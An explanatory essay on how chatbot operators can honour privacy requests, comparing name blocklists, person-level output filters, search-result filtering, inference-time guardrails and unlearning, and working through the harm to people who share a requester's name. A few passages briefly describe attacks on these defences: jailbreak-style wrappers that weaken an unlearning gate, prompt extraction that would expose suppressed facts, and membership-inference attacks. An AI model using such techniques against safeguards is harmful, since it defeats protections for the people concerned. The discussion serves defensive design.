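The block can also hurt the person it is meant to protect. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) complained that such a system could make people disappear because of its own mistake, with little recourse. A lawyer or bookkeeper who needs clients to find him may prefer that the system remove only the false statement. The error message can make people curious. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported users' concern about the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention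 to it. A client who saw the chatbot stop at Jens Jensen's name might suspect something much worse than an old bankruptcy.

### Counting the people affected

If the company blocked "Jens Jensen" at the bookkeeper's request, it would affect 2,815 other people in Denmark alone. Few countries publish counts of full names, but an operator can make a rough estimate from separate counts of first names and surnames:

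people with the full name ≈ (people with the first name × people with the surname) ÷ population

In a hypothetical country of 300 million people, with 3 million Davids and 30,000 Mayers, the formula gives 300 people named David Mayer. It assumes that parents choose first names without regard to surnames, so it would underestimate the number of people named Jens Jensen in the United States, where both names are most common in families of Scandinavian descent. Ars Technica guessed that there were hundreds or even thousands of real David Mayers.

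The number of people affected rises quickly as requests accumulate, because common names are likely to be among the first blocked. Suppose 10,000 of Denmark's roughly 6 million residents, chosen at random, each obtain a name block. Each resident then has a 1 in 600 chance of being a requester. A name with n bearers stays available only if none of them is a requester, so its chance of being blocked is 1 − (599/600)ⁿ. For Jens Jensen, with 2,816 bearers, that chance is 99%.

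The next table applies the formula to the whole country. The shares in the first two rows come from the Danish register figures for 2019, and the split of the remaining 54% is invented.

| People with the same name | Share of residents | Chance that the name gets blocked | People whose name gets blocked |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 39% | 0.17% | 3,900 |
| 2 | 7% | 0.33% | 1,400 |
| 10 | 29% | 1.7% | 28,800 |
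| 100 | 20% | 15.4% | 184,400 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 81.1% | 243,400 |
| Total | 100% | | 461,900 |

On these assumptions, 10,000 requests would block the names of nearly 8% of the population, including about 452,000 people who had made no request, or about 45 namesakes per request. The first request would affect 72 namesakes on average, but later requests would often concern names that were already blocked.

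Common names account for most of the harm to namesakes. If the company refused to block any name shared by 100 or more people, it could still block the names of 7,500 of the 10,000 requesters, and the number of namesakes affected would fall to about 26,600.

Real requesters would not be a random sample, since people with press coverage have more reason to ask for erasure. The estimate also leaves out namesakes abroad and people who have died, such as Jens Jensen, the landscape architect who designed parks in Chicago. But 10,000 requests is a reasonable assumption, since Google processed around 3 million in its first five years of handling such requests, according to Edwards and Binns.

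### When a name block is defensible

An operator can add a name to a filter's blocklist within minutes, whereas retraining a large model can take months. The filter also works predictably on the exact string listed. Zittrain considers a coarse filter the only way to be sure of removing a particular word, because a model's answers are so hard to predict. Filtering is also cheap, and Techdirt suggests it may be the cheapest way for AI companies to fend off people who threaten to sue, but doubts that it can last or work for large numbers of names.

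Blocking a name is easiest to justify when the name is rare, like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer. Before blocking a rare name, the company should search population registers and the web, including abroad, for other people with that name. It should repeat the search from time to time, because someone else with the name may later enter public life.

Danger to life can justify briefly blocking even a very common name. Suppose the chatbot began telling users that Jens Jensen, a bookkeeper in Aarhus, had abused children, and an angry crowd gathered outside his house. Blocking the name for a weekend to stop the story would be reasonable, even though it would affect everyone else called Jens Jensen. If the danger came from an address or phone number, the company should block that instead, since few other people share it. For a woman hiding from a violent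 former husband, a name block could even backfire, because if the error appeared only for listed names, he could learn that she had contacted the company.

An emergency block on a common name should last days, just long enough for staff to reproduce the dangerous output and build a narrower filter. A block on a rare name can last longer if staff review it at least once a year and whenever the company releases a new model. Every block should expire unless someone renews it. Otherwise it can last for years. OpenAI's early-2023 patch was still stopping answers about Turley in April 2025, although he said in December 2024 that OpenAI had never contacted him.

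The bookkeeper's request meets neither condition. His name is very common, and nobody is in danger because of a bankruptcy in 2009. If the company needs time to build a narrower filter, it can exclude the newspaper article from the chatbot's web search in the meantime.

### A public record of blocks

Zittrain sees the blocked names as a small, unusually visible example of how companies shape their chatbots' output. Companies also train models to favor certain answers and give them instructions that users do not normally see. He argues that companies should disclose these interventions because they can involve social and moral judgments, and he calls for an independent record of them. His example is Lumen, a Berkman Klein Center database of changes made to Google Search in response to legal demands over copyright and some other issues. Lumen does not yet cover privacy demands, because of the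 complications they involve.

A public list of blocked names would expose the people who had asked for privacy. A useful record could omit the names and give, for each block, the start and expiry dates, the general reason, the products covered, the estimated number of namesakes, and whether the person had asked for it. A regulator could hold the names separately and test them. Such a record would have shown in 2023 that OpenAI was blocking professors on its own initiative, but Zittrain instead learned of his block from his students.

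The company should also notify the person whose name it blocks, especially if that person made no request. It should show users a message explaining that it restricts some names and giving namesakes a way to object. The message could also appear for other restricted content, so that it doesn't reveal who made a request.

Users can't reliably find out why a name is blocked by asking the chatbot. After OpenAI unblocked the name David Mayer, The Independent asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to write it. The answer listed privacy concerns, biased data, incomplete datasets and a possible problem with its filters. These were probably guesses, because the model is unlikely to have had any information about why the name was blocked.

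## Suppressing one person's data and sparing namesakes

Person-level suppression withholds a statement only when it is about the requester. For the bookkeeper, it would remove "he filed for bankruptcy in 2009" from an answer about him but would not change answers about the teacher or the planning director. The software therefore has to determine whom a sentence describes, which a name block does not do.

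### From a name to a decision

Suppose a user asks who Jens Jensen is, and the model drafts this answer: "Jens Jensen keeps the books for small firms in Aarhus. He filed for bankruptcy in 2009 but has since settled his debts. Another Jens Jensen is a planning director on Zealand."

The filter first looks for the requester's name in the question, the draft and any retrieved pages. This search can be loose, because a match only starts a closer check. Searching for "J. Jensen" as well would be harmful in a name block, but here it only takes some computing time. Spelling is also a poor guide to identity. *MediaGraph* (2026), which analyzes Indian news, gives the example of Bhupinder Singh and Bhupendra Singh, who are different people, while Lalu Prasad and Lalu Prasad Yadav are the same politician.

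Operators should search for the listed names directly instead of relying on a language model to notice them. Pham and colleagues found that even the strongest models missed or misclassified up to 20% of the unusual names they tested. One privacy tool was up to four times as likely to miss a name when the text also contained something that looked like an instruction, such as a user's request to keep a certain word intact.

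Next, the filter gathers jobs, places, dates, employers and relatives as context. It has to look beyond the sentence containing the name. The bankruptcy sentence in the draft uses only "he", so the filter must connect it with the bookkeeper in the previous sentence. If the whole answer is "Yes, in 2009", the filter has to take the context from the user's question.

The filter then compares this context with a stored profile of the requester. If they match, it checks whether each statement falls under the request the company granted. The bookkeeper's request covers his bankruptcy but not his work for small firms. The filter should also remove the remark that he has settled his debts, since it implies he had some.

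*REDaCT* (2026) describes a small classifier that could do this last check. It estimates the probability that each sentence of a model's written reasoning reveals something the model should have forgotten, and flags sentences whose probability exceeds a threshold. Its training examples included refusals labeled as harmless, so that it would not flag the system's own refusals.

Finally, the filter can delete the second sentence of the draft above and keep the rest. If the user asked only about the bankruptcy, nothing useful would remain, so the chatbot should decline. If it's unclear which Jensen the user means, the chatbot can ask.

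*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system similar to this one, but without a step for telling namesakes apart. After the model drafts an answer, the system searches a store of forbidden facts for those that best match the wording of the question and draft. An add-on to the model then checks whether the draft reveals any of them and, if so, rewrites it. On average, answers took 1.32 times as long as they did without the system.

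The team tested the system on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Some questions described an author without naming her, for instance as "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books". Checking the draft reduced leaks by 69.2%, leaving nearly a third of them, while an older method that screens the user's question reduced leaks by 11.2%.

The rewriting step is risky for real people, so a filter should delete information rather than replace it. In what appear to be examples of its corrections, the system changes the occupation of an invented author's father from civil engineer to "renowned artist" in one answer and "chef" in another. This does no harm because the family isn't real. But if a filter replaced the bookkeeper's bankruptcy with some other plausible event, the company would be publishing a new false statement about him, possibly one taken from a namesake's life.

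### Matching a mention to a person

The usual form of this task is entity linking, which means connecting a name in a text to the right entry in a knowledge base such as Wikipedia or Wikidata. A typical system finds the name, retrieves candidate entries, and picks the one that best fits the context. It can also return "NIL" if no entry fits.

The bookkeeper has no entry in the knowledge base, so an ordinary linker can never return him. If the planning director has one, the linker may assign every mention of Jens Jensen to him. The filter therefore needs to determine only whether a given mention and a stored profile refer to the same person. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, distinguish this pairwise comparison from linking to a knowledge base, and note that it doesn't require a complete list of the people who might be meant.

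Statisticians have a standard way to make such comparisons, the Fellegi-Sunter model, which they developed for matching records across files. For each detail, it uses the probability m that the detail agrees when both records describe the same person, and the probability u that it agrees when they describe different people. If the details are independent,

odds that it is the same person = prior odds × (m₁ ÷ u₁) × (m₂ ÷ u₂) × …

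Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that 20 of every 1,000 answers containing "Jens Jensen" are about the bookkeeper, so the prior odds are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Of the answers about him, 90% mention Aarhus, compared with 6% of the answers about other people, a ratio of 15. For bookkeeping, the figures are 80% and 0.5%, a ratio of 160. An answer that mentions only Aarhus then has odds of 15 to 49 of being about him, a probability of 23%. If it also mentions bookkeeping, the odds rise to about 49 to 1, a probability of 98%.

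Personal details are rarely independent. *FlexRL* (2026), which documents a record-matching program, warns that occupation and sex were associated in its example data, although the program assumes they are independent. For Jensen, "bookkeeper" and "accounts for small firms" are almost the same clue, and counting both would make the filter's confidence much too high.

### How accurate is the matching?

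Entity linkers do fairly well on prominent subjects and much worse on obscure ones. *LELA* (2026) compares four systems by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of a system's links that are correct with the share of all correct links that it finds. The best system scored 78 on news and 42 on science. LELA itself scored 56 on MHERCL, a benchmark built from historical texts.

Identifying the right person is even harder when that person is not on Wikipedia. *Evaluation of LLMs on Long-tail Entity Linking in Historical Documents* (2025) reports that one of the best tools found only about 15% of the less-known entities in its test. Language models were more likely to identify the right entity when they had enough context.

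Chen and Zhang tested how much context matters when people share a name. They gave five language models pairs of mentions from sources on the Mongol world and asked whether both referred to the same person, with "same", "different" and "ambiguous" as the possible answers. Five of the pairs used identical names for different people. The models got none of their 25 decisions on these pairs right when given only the names. When they also had a short sourced description of each person, they got 24 right and answered "ambiguous" once.

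In the names-only test, a model could be marked wrong either for answering "ambiguous" or for treating two people as one. Three of the models never gave a wrong "same" or "different" from names alone, so they must have answered "ambiguous" for all five pairs, which was sensible. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, never answered "ambiguous" and merged each pair into one person. A suppression filter using a model like Qwen3-8B would treat every Jens Jensen as the bookkeeper.

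Qwen3-8B also made 13 mistakes on the 108 pairs that came with descriptions, each time treating two different people as the same person. It classified ten of these pairs correctly when given only the descriptions, without the names. In four of the 13 cases, its explanation included conflicting facts, but it still answered "same". An operator using a small model might therefore hide the name during the comparison, since the filter has already matched the names. However, the overall difference between showing and hiding names was not statistically significant, and the other four models did better with the names visible.

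These results are encouraging, but Chen and Zhang selected pairs with independent evidence on both sides. A chatbot's answer may contain only one vague clause about a private person, and no model can tell namesakes apart from text that doesn't distinguish them.

*Structure-Guided Entity Resolution* (2026) reports 99.02% accuracy on 50,000 pairs of Indian identity records, using a model trained on the structure of personal names. Such a model can help recognize when two spellings refer to the same person, but its accuracy doesn't show that it could separate the three men in the running example, who spell their name identically.

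### Why a small error rate can still silence namesakes

A filter's sensitivity is the share of answers about the requester that it stops, and its specificity is the share of answers about other people that it lets through. Suppose 1,000 answers contain the name "Jens Jensen" and 20 of them are about the bookkeeper, who has asked the company to suppress everything about him.

| Method | Rightly stopped, out of 20 | Wrongly stopped, out of 980 | Share of stopped answers that concern him |
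|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Name block | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Filter with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Filter with 95% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity | 19 | about 5 | about 79% |

When a filter is right 95% of the time, most of the answers it stops are about somebody else, because there are 49 times as many answers about namesakes as about the requester. The problem gets worse as the name gets more common. If only two of the 1,000 answers concerned the requester, even the better filter would wrongly stop five answers for every two it rightly stopped.

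The same thing happens with real records. In *FlexRL*'s example with Italian survey data, a simple method that matches people on shared attributes found 710 of 898 true pairs and 3,494 false ones. *FlexRL*'s own method found 297 true pairs and 103 false ones. Another program found 20 true pairs and no false ones.

An operator chooses between these outcomes mainly by setting the threshold for a match. *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026) notes that German official statisticians usually design record matching to minimize false matches. *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking* (2025) concludes that for little-known entities, answering "no match" is often better than risking a wrong link. In a suppression filter, however, a strict threshold shifts the harm from namesakes to requesters, because a wrong "no match" lets the requester's data through. *It's All About the Confidence*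 (2026) found that wrong "no match" answers were a prominent source of error in its own linking system.

That shift seems right for an old bankruptcy. An occasional leak does the bookkeeper limited damage, and the other Jensens never asked to have their information suppressed. But if the filter protects the address of a woman hiding from a violent former husband, a single leak could be fatal, so the company should accept more false matches.

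A high average specificity can also hide errors that all affect one person. Suppose 4 of the 980 answers concern a second bookkeeper in Aarhus named Jens Jensen, and a filter stops those 4 and no others. Its specificity is 99.6%, better than the best filter in the table, but the chatbot no longer describes that man at all. The company should therefore measure errors separately for the namesakes who most resemble the requester.

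### Everything, one topic or one claim

What the company agrees to suppress affects namesakes as much as the filter's accuracy does.

| Target | What the filter must recognize | What a namesake loses if the filter mistakes him for the requester |
|---|---|---|
| Everything about the bookkeeper | The person | The whole description of him |
| The bookkeeper's past debts | The person and the topic | Statements about his own debts, if there are any |
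| The false claim that the bookkeeper committed fraud | The person and the claim | A true report of his own fraud conviction, in the rare case that he has one |

If the filter uses the first target, it hides lawful information every time it mistakes a namesake for the person who requested erasure. Most of these mistakes have no effect with a narrower target, because the answer about the namesake contains nothing for the filter to remove.

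Suppose the company suppresses only the bankruptcy. Of the 20 answers about the bookkeeper, 8 mention it. Of the 980 about other people, 10 mention some bankruptcy. The filter first checks each answer for a bankruptcy, catching 95% of those that mention one and wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. About 29 of the 980 answers then reach the identity check. At 95% specificity, that check wrongly stops one or two of them, compared with 49 if it ran on all 980. Together, the two checks stop about 7 of the 8 answers that mention the bookkeeper's bankruptcy. These figures assume that the two checks err independently, which is optimistic, but the gain is large enough that the exact figures hardly matter.

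Suppressing a single false claim is the safest option for namesakes, but it is harder to filter. The false story that the mayor Brian Hood went to prison for bribery and the true story that he was the whistleblower share much the same vocabulary and topic. To block only the false one, a filter must distinguish who did what. A topic filter would probably block both, leaving Hood without credit for his role as whistleblower.

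Even when a claim is false, it matters which person it is about. Another Brian Hood may really have gone to prison for bribery, and the public may have good reason to read about him.

The company should therefore suppress only what is needed to resolve the complaint. A request to suppress everything about a person is sometimes justified, for instance when a private person faces threats, but the identity check then needs to be far more accurate than for a single claim.

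### Filters on search results

If the chatbot gets the bankruptcy from a web search, the operator can withhold the page before the model reads it. Staff have already established which Jensen the 2009 article describes, so the software only has to match the article's web address. This spares namesakes better than a filter that has to infer whom a sentence is about.

Search-engine delisting gives people some of what *Privacy, freedom of expression, and the right to be forgotten in Europe* (2025) calls "practical obscurity", but only in searches for their name. A chatbot that followed exactly the same rule could still name them in response to other questions. If a user asked about bankrupt bookkeepers in Aarhus, the chatbot could run a search without Jensen's name, retrieve the article, and name him in its answer.

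The operator can drop the article from searches that include the name and mask Jensen's name in the text that other searches retrieve. This is better than excluding the article from every search, because a user researching Aarhus bankruptcies can still read the rest of it. If the page is a directory or court list that also mentions the teacher, masking only the bookkeeper's entry keeps the teacher's available.

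A search filter misses copies of the article at other URLs unless the operator looks for them. It also doesn't stop the model from repeating what it has memorized, so the operator still needs to check the model's draft.

### Guardrails inside the model

Some methods alter a model's internal computation while it answers, without changing its weights. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) first sort the texts to be forgotten into clusters. For each cluster, they record the average of the model's activations, which are the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text.

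A separate small program converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares that list with the center of each cluster. If the similarity reaches a threshold, the system shifts the model's activations away from the recorded pattern, which makes the forgotten answer less likely. Otherwise, the model runs as usual.

In tests on TOFU's invented authors, this gate opened for 86% of the questions it was meant to catch and 1% of unrelated ones. The 86% fell to 74% when the researchers wrapped the questions in text designed to get around safety measures. Even a 1% error rate would affect 10,000 of every million unrelated questions.

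The gate is poorly suited to telling namesakes apart. Its program places texts on the same topic close together regardless of wording, and it places "Who is Jens Jensen?" in the same spot whichever man the user means. The gate also receives only the question, so it could not use details that first appear in the answer. An operator could add an identity check before the gate, but that would require most of the components of a draft filter.

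*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) adds this kind of closer check to a similar gate. The system summarizes each cluster of forgotten texts as a written rule, for example that the user is asking for instructions to make a hazardous substance. If a question comes close to a cluster, a language model checks whether the rule applies. In a test on hazardous knowledge with Qwen3-14B, the system wrongly refused 3.3% of general-knowledge questions, compared with 28.4% for a simpler filter that only asked a model whether the question was in the forbidden area.

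A written rule could specify which person it covers: "The question concerns the 2009 bankruptcy of the Jens Jensen who keeps books in Aarhus, and not anyone else of that name." Neither study reports a test with real people who share a name, so we don't know how well a model would follow that rule.

Both methods suppress information without deleting it. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes suppression, which may leave the data recoverable, from removing the data's influence on the model. Turani and colleagues say that anyone who has the weights, or who removes the store of recorded patterns, gets the original model back. Their method therefore suits a company that keeps its weights private.

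### "Who is Jens Jensen?"

When a prompt contains only a name, the filter has nothing to match. The model may describe one Jensen, describe several, or blend them into one person. The best answer is usually a statement that several people have the name, followed by either a few examples or a question about which one the user means.

Chatbots have tended not to ask for clarification unprompted. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who is Ben Stone?", a name several characters share. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized the ambiguous ones fairly often, commonly 60–80% of the time. When simply asked the question, the models almost always answered it. Even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions, and supplying retrieved text lowered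 that rate further.

The models in this study, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may ask clarifying questions more often. Still, an operator that wants such questions should build them into the system. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that collects experts' public writings, uses one web search and one language model call to check whether a name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks the person. When no user is present, the tool stops and reports which setting would resolve the ambiguity, so that it does not combine, for example, an economist and a basketball coach who share a name.

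When the chatbot asks which person the user means, the choices should not mention suppressed information. "Do you mean the teacher, the planning director or the bookkeeper who went bankrupt?" would reveal what the company agreed to suppress. The chatbot should also ask about ambiguous names in general, because asking only about names on the suppression list would reveal who is on it.

Sometimes asking is impossible, such as when an automated program is summarizing thousands of documents. If a draft says only "Jens Jensen went bankrupt in 2009", the filter should remove that sentence and keep the rest. A reader could take the sentence to be about any Jens Jensen, so removing it protects his namesakes too.

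### Two bookkeepers in one town

Suppose Aarhus does have a second bookkeeper named Jens Jensen, and the chatbot mentions both men equally often. Based on name, town and occupation alone, the probability that a matching text is about the requester cannot exceed 50%, however good the model is. The profile needs another detail, such as the firm's name, a middle name, or a year of birth that appears in the sources.

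If no such detail is available, the harm to the namesake depends on what the company suppresses. Suppressing everything about the requester would also remove the second bookkeeper from the chatbot's answers, and he may depend on new clients finding him. The company should refuse that remedy until it can tell the two men apart. Suppressing only the 2009 bankruptcy would help the second man, who didn't go bankrupt, because a chatbot that can't distinguish them would sometimes have said he did.

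### When suppression makes a namesake look guilty

A filter can classify every sentence correctly and still leave readers with a false belief. Suppose a resident has heard that "a Jens Jensen" went bankrupt in 2009, and asks the chatbot about people with that name. Because the company has suppressed everything about the bookkeeper who went bankrupt, the chatbot describes only the teacher and the planning director. The resident may conclude that one of them went bankrupt, and may suspect the director in particular because he handles valuable building permits.

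This is another reason to suppress the bankruptcy rather than everything about the man. If the answer still mentions a bookkeeper in Aarhus, the resident at least knows there are other candidates. Any answer about a common name could also include a note that other people share the name and that the list may be incomplete.

Rewriting can cause the same error more directly. If the filter returns a draft to the model and tells it to leave out the bookkeeper, the model may keep the bankruptcy and attribute it to the next Jensen in the answer. The filter should therefore check whether the final version links the bankruptcy to any Jens Jensen, not only the requester.

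Direct questions are harder. If a user asks whether the planning director went bankrupt, the chatbot should be able to say that it has found no sign of it. But if it says the same about the teacher and then declines to answer about the bookkeeper, the user can infer that the bookkeeper went bankrupt. The chatbot could reduce this risk with a general policy of declining questions about private individuals' debts and answering those about public officials when the information bears on their office. It would then give the same reply about the teacher and the bookkeeper, so the user couldn't infer anything about either of them from it.

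### Keeping a profile of someone who asked to be forgotten

The stored profile that lets the filter recognize the bookkeeper is itself a risk. Profiles for thousands of requesters would form a list of people's old convictions, debts and illnesses, searchable by name, and a thief could get this information from the list far more easily than from the model.

The bookkeeper supplied the details in his profile himself so that the company could act on his request, and CNIL accepts a list of requesters as a fallback. Such profiles therefore seem permissible despite Grasshoff and colleagues' strict reading of Article 11 of the GDPR.

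The company can start by storing less. The filter doesn't need the article's text, the size of the requester's debts or the names of his creditors. The company also shouldn't build full profiles of his namesakes to compare him with. It can rely on public information about the planning director's office, and for everyone else it only needs to know that they are not the requester.

Pan and Wang go further and discard the original texts once their system has produced the rules and cluster centers. They say nobody can recover the raw texts from these. That may be true for a rule about a broad subject. But a rule precise enough to spare the other Jensens has to mention a bookkeeper, Aarhus and a bankruptcy, so it contains the fact the bookkeeper wants forgotten.

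Another approach is to use a hash function, which turns a piece of text into a string of characters that looks random. The same text always gives the same string, so software can check for a match without storing the text. Changing one letter gives a completely different string.

That property makes exact hashes a bad way to match context. "Aarhus" and its older spelling "Århus" have unrelated hashes, as do "bookkeeper", "accountant" and the Danish "bogholder". *EnsembleLink* (2026) reports a task of matching different versions of city names, on which exact matching got none right and a standard statistical method got 71.3%. To catch such variants, the German census study compares names and birthplaces by a graded similarity score, which can't be computed from exact hashes.

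The company could convert each detail to a standard code before hashing it, for example by putting bookkeepers, accountants and auditors into one category. This would catch more wordings, but the requester's details would also match those of more of his namesakes.

Names are also easy to recover from their hashes. Someone who stole the list could run every common Danish name through the same function and look for matches. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret, prevents this as long as the secret is stored elsewhere and stays safe. A reasonable system uses hashes only where an exact match is enough.

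| Detail | How to store it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Address of the 2009 article | Keyed hash | The software can put web addresses into a standard form and compare them exactly |
| Name and known spellings | Keyed hashes | They only start the closer check |
| Occupation, town and firm | Encrypted text | The filter must recognize other wordings |
| The bankruptcy | Encrypted text | The filter must recognize paraphrases |

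The filter would decrypt Jensen's profile only after one of the hashes matched. It should run as a separate service that returns only a verdict on each sentence. Pan and Wang also offer a version that saves computation by putting the relevant rules into the model's own instructions, so that a single call both checks the question and answers it. For personal data, the saving isn't worth the risk, because a user who got the model to repeat its instructions would see the suppressed fact. Few employees should have access to the profiles, and the service's logs should not record which requester matched which conversation.

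Access limits can't stop people from learning something from the model's answers. Turani and colleagues tested five attacks that try to tell forgotten texts from others by how the model responds to them. Before suppression, the attacks succeeded almost perfectly. With the gate on, four of the five scored about 0.25 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores that low still carry information, because an attacker who knows about the defense can reverse his guesses and score about 0.75. Suppression had made the forgotten texts unusually improbable, so they stood out. CNIL warns of this kind of exposure when it asks operators to assess their lists.

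If the bookkeeper withdraws his request, or the company stops using the model, the company should delete his profile. The general rules that CNIL prefers would make some profiles unnecessary. But a policy of declining all questions about private individuals' debts also withholds the information from users who have a good reason to ask, including clients considering a bookkeeper who has never made a request.

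## Removing a person from the model's weights

A filter leaves the bankruptcy in the model's weights, so any copy that runs without the filter can still mention it. Unlearning changes the weights and aims to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on the 2009 article.

### Retraining, in whole or in part

Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the texts, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different weights. Xu and colleagues therefore define exact unlearning by comparing probability distributions. If A is the training procedure, D the training data and F the part to forget, an unlearning procedure U is exact when

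U(A(D), F) has the same distribution as A(D without F)

The two models must agree on more than a list of test questions. Approximate unlearning aims to come close to this standard, and for large language models the evidence is usually tests rather than a proof.

Retraining from scratch removes a person's data completely, provided the developer finds every text it has to leave out. The developer can reduce the computation this takes by planning ahead. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme called SISA, in which the developer splits the training data into shards and trains a separate part of the system on each. A deletion then requires retraining only the parts trained on the deleted text, but the developer has to store more and keep the data divided the same way for as long as the model is in use.

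With 20 shards, removing a single article takes about a twentieth of the full training work. But if ten texts mention the bookkeeper and are spread at random, each shard has a 40% chance of containing at least one, since 1 − (19/20)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, so about eight shards would need retraining on average. The planning director's 200 press reports would almost certainly be spread across all 20. Putting each person's texts in one shard would help, but the developer would have to work out which Jens Jensen each text concerns before training began. Each part of the system would also learn from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious drawback for a language model.

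### Training a model to forget

Approximate methods start with the finished model and train it a little further. They use a forget set and usually also a retain set, which contains examples the model should still handle as before. The standard objective adds a loss for each:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ × L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, and λ sets how much the retain set counts. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, the average of −log p over the retain set. For the bookkeeper, the forget set might contain the question "Did the Aarhus bookkeeper Jens Jensen go bankrupt?" with the answer "Yes, in 2009". The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

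Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. For a question x and answer y in the forget set, it uses

L_forget = average of log p(y | x)

Training lowers the logarithm of the answer's probability. This logarithm has no lower limit, and the gradient doesn't weaken as the answer becomes improbable, so training can keep damaging the model long after it has stopped giving the answer.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) fixes this by comparing the model with its original version, whose probabilities are p₀:

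L_forget = (2/β) × average of log(1 + [p(y | x) ÷ p₀(y | x)]^β)

This loss cannot fall below zero. An answer's weight in training shrinks as its probability falls below its value in the original model. With β set to 1, an answer at a tenth of its original probability has 18% of its initial weight. A later variant, SimNPO, does not use the original model.

Representation-based methods work on the model's activations. One of them, RMU, pushes the activations for forget-set text toward a fixed random direction u, and keeps those for retain-set text where they were:

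L = average over forget set of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + λ × average over retain set of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

In this formula, h(x) is the activation at a chosen layer, h₀(x) is its value in the original model, and c is a fixed number.

Raising λ can improve the forgetting as well as the model's other answers. In tests of NPO that Xu and colleagues describe, it did both at first and weakened the forgetting only later. But the retain set directly protects only what it samples, so it matters a great deal to the teacher and the planning director whether it includes anyone like them.

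### Why a person is harder to remove than a document

A publisher who wants a novel removed can supply the text, but the bookkeeper has no equivalent file. The model may have learned about him from the 2009 article, a business directory and a forum post that calls him "the bankrupt from the harbor office". It might also infer the bankruptcy from a report that his creditors recovered a third of their money, even if the report never uses the word.

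Some personal data are easier to isolate than others. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* that nobody can work out one person's social insurance number from another's, or from a birthday. Events in someone's life are harder to isolate because they are tied to other events and other people.

Researchers distinguish between removing particular facts and removing everything a model has learned about a person. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that many methods meant to remove everything still remove only the facts on a list, and that the results depend heavily on how good the list is.

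Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, measured both problems in a model that had learned ten facts about each of 20 invented authors. They applied gradient ascent to five of the ten to try to make the model forget them. In a second run, they also applied it to five facts per author that the model had never learned. The table shows the probability the model gave to correct answers.

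| Answers about | Before | After forgetting five learned facts per author | After also "forgetting" five unlearned ones |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The facts on the request | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| The same authors' other learned facts | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Other invented authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

The model assigned lower probability to other facts about the same authors, but its probabilities for facts about different authors fell by almost as much. The drop was general damage to the model, and the forgetting had hardly spread from the listed facts to other facts about the same person. Adding facts the model had never learned to the list barely improved the forgetting and made the damage much worse. A requester who lists everything he wants removed, as a precaution, could therefore get a worse result than one who lists only what the audit found.

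The company may also lack the training text, especially if it built its chatbot on another developer's model. Kim and colleagues' own method, CONFS, builds the forget set from the model's answers instead. It prompts the model with the person's name, uses GPT-4o to break the answers into single facts, asks follow-up questions, and discards answers that the model doesn't repeat consistently.

Gradient ascent with the CONFS forget set lowered the probability of the unwanted answers to 0.37, compared with 0.30 when the researchers used the benchmark's own data. Answers about other authors kept a probability of 0.62, compared with 0.33 with the benchmark's data. However, 54% of the CONFS forget set concerned things that were never in the training data. That share was higher, at 68% and 91%, for two simpler ways of questioning the model.

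CONFS starts from a name, which is a serious weakness when several people share it. If the company prompted its model with "Jens Jensen", the answers would probably mix facts about all three men, so the forget set would include the director's building permits and the teacher's school. Staff would have to sort the facts by person before training.

### Facts that many texts repeat

A fact that appears often in the training text is harder to remove. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small GPT-2 models (20 million to 210 million parameters) on 10,000 invented biographies. One group of biographies appeared ten times as often as the rest. The researchers then made the models unlearn answers to questions about the people, such as who employed them.

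In the smallest model, gradient ascent pushed the score on those questions well below 20% for frequent and rare biographies alike. But when given the opening of a biography to complete, the model still scored about 20 percentage points higher on the frequent ones. Larger models suppressed the answers more effectively while keeping more of the biographies. When the researchers instead trained a model to reply "I don't know", its score for completing the biographies never fell below 98%.

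Krishnan and colleagues found the same effect of frequency in OLMo-7B, an open model whose training text is public. They used real facts, such as the capitals of countries, and compared a frequent group with a group that appeared at least 100 times less often. The model lost the rare facts faster and more completely.

This mostly helps the people with the strongest requests. A local newspaper named the warehouse worker Anne Nielsen once, in 2006, so her conviction should be easier to remove than the mayor's land sale, which the company has good reason to keep anyway. The exception is a private person caught up in a widely reported story, whose details should be harder to remove.

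### Experiments on invented people

Researchers have to know what a model learned before they can tell whether it has forgotten it, so they often test unlearning on invented people. TOFU, which Maini and colleagues released in 2024, has 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each. Researchers briefly train a model on all the authors, make it unlearn some of them, commonly 10%, and compare it with a model that was never trained on those authors. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the methods in the original tests completely deleted the information without making the model worse.

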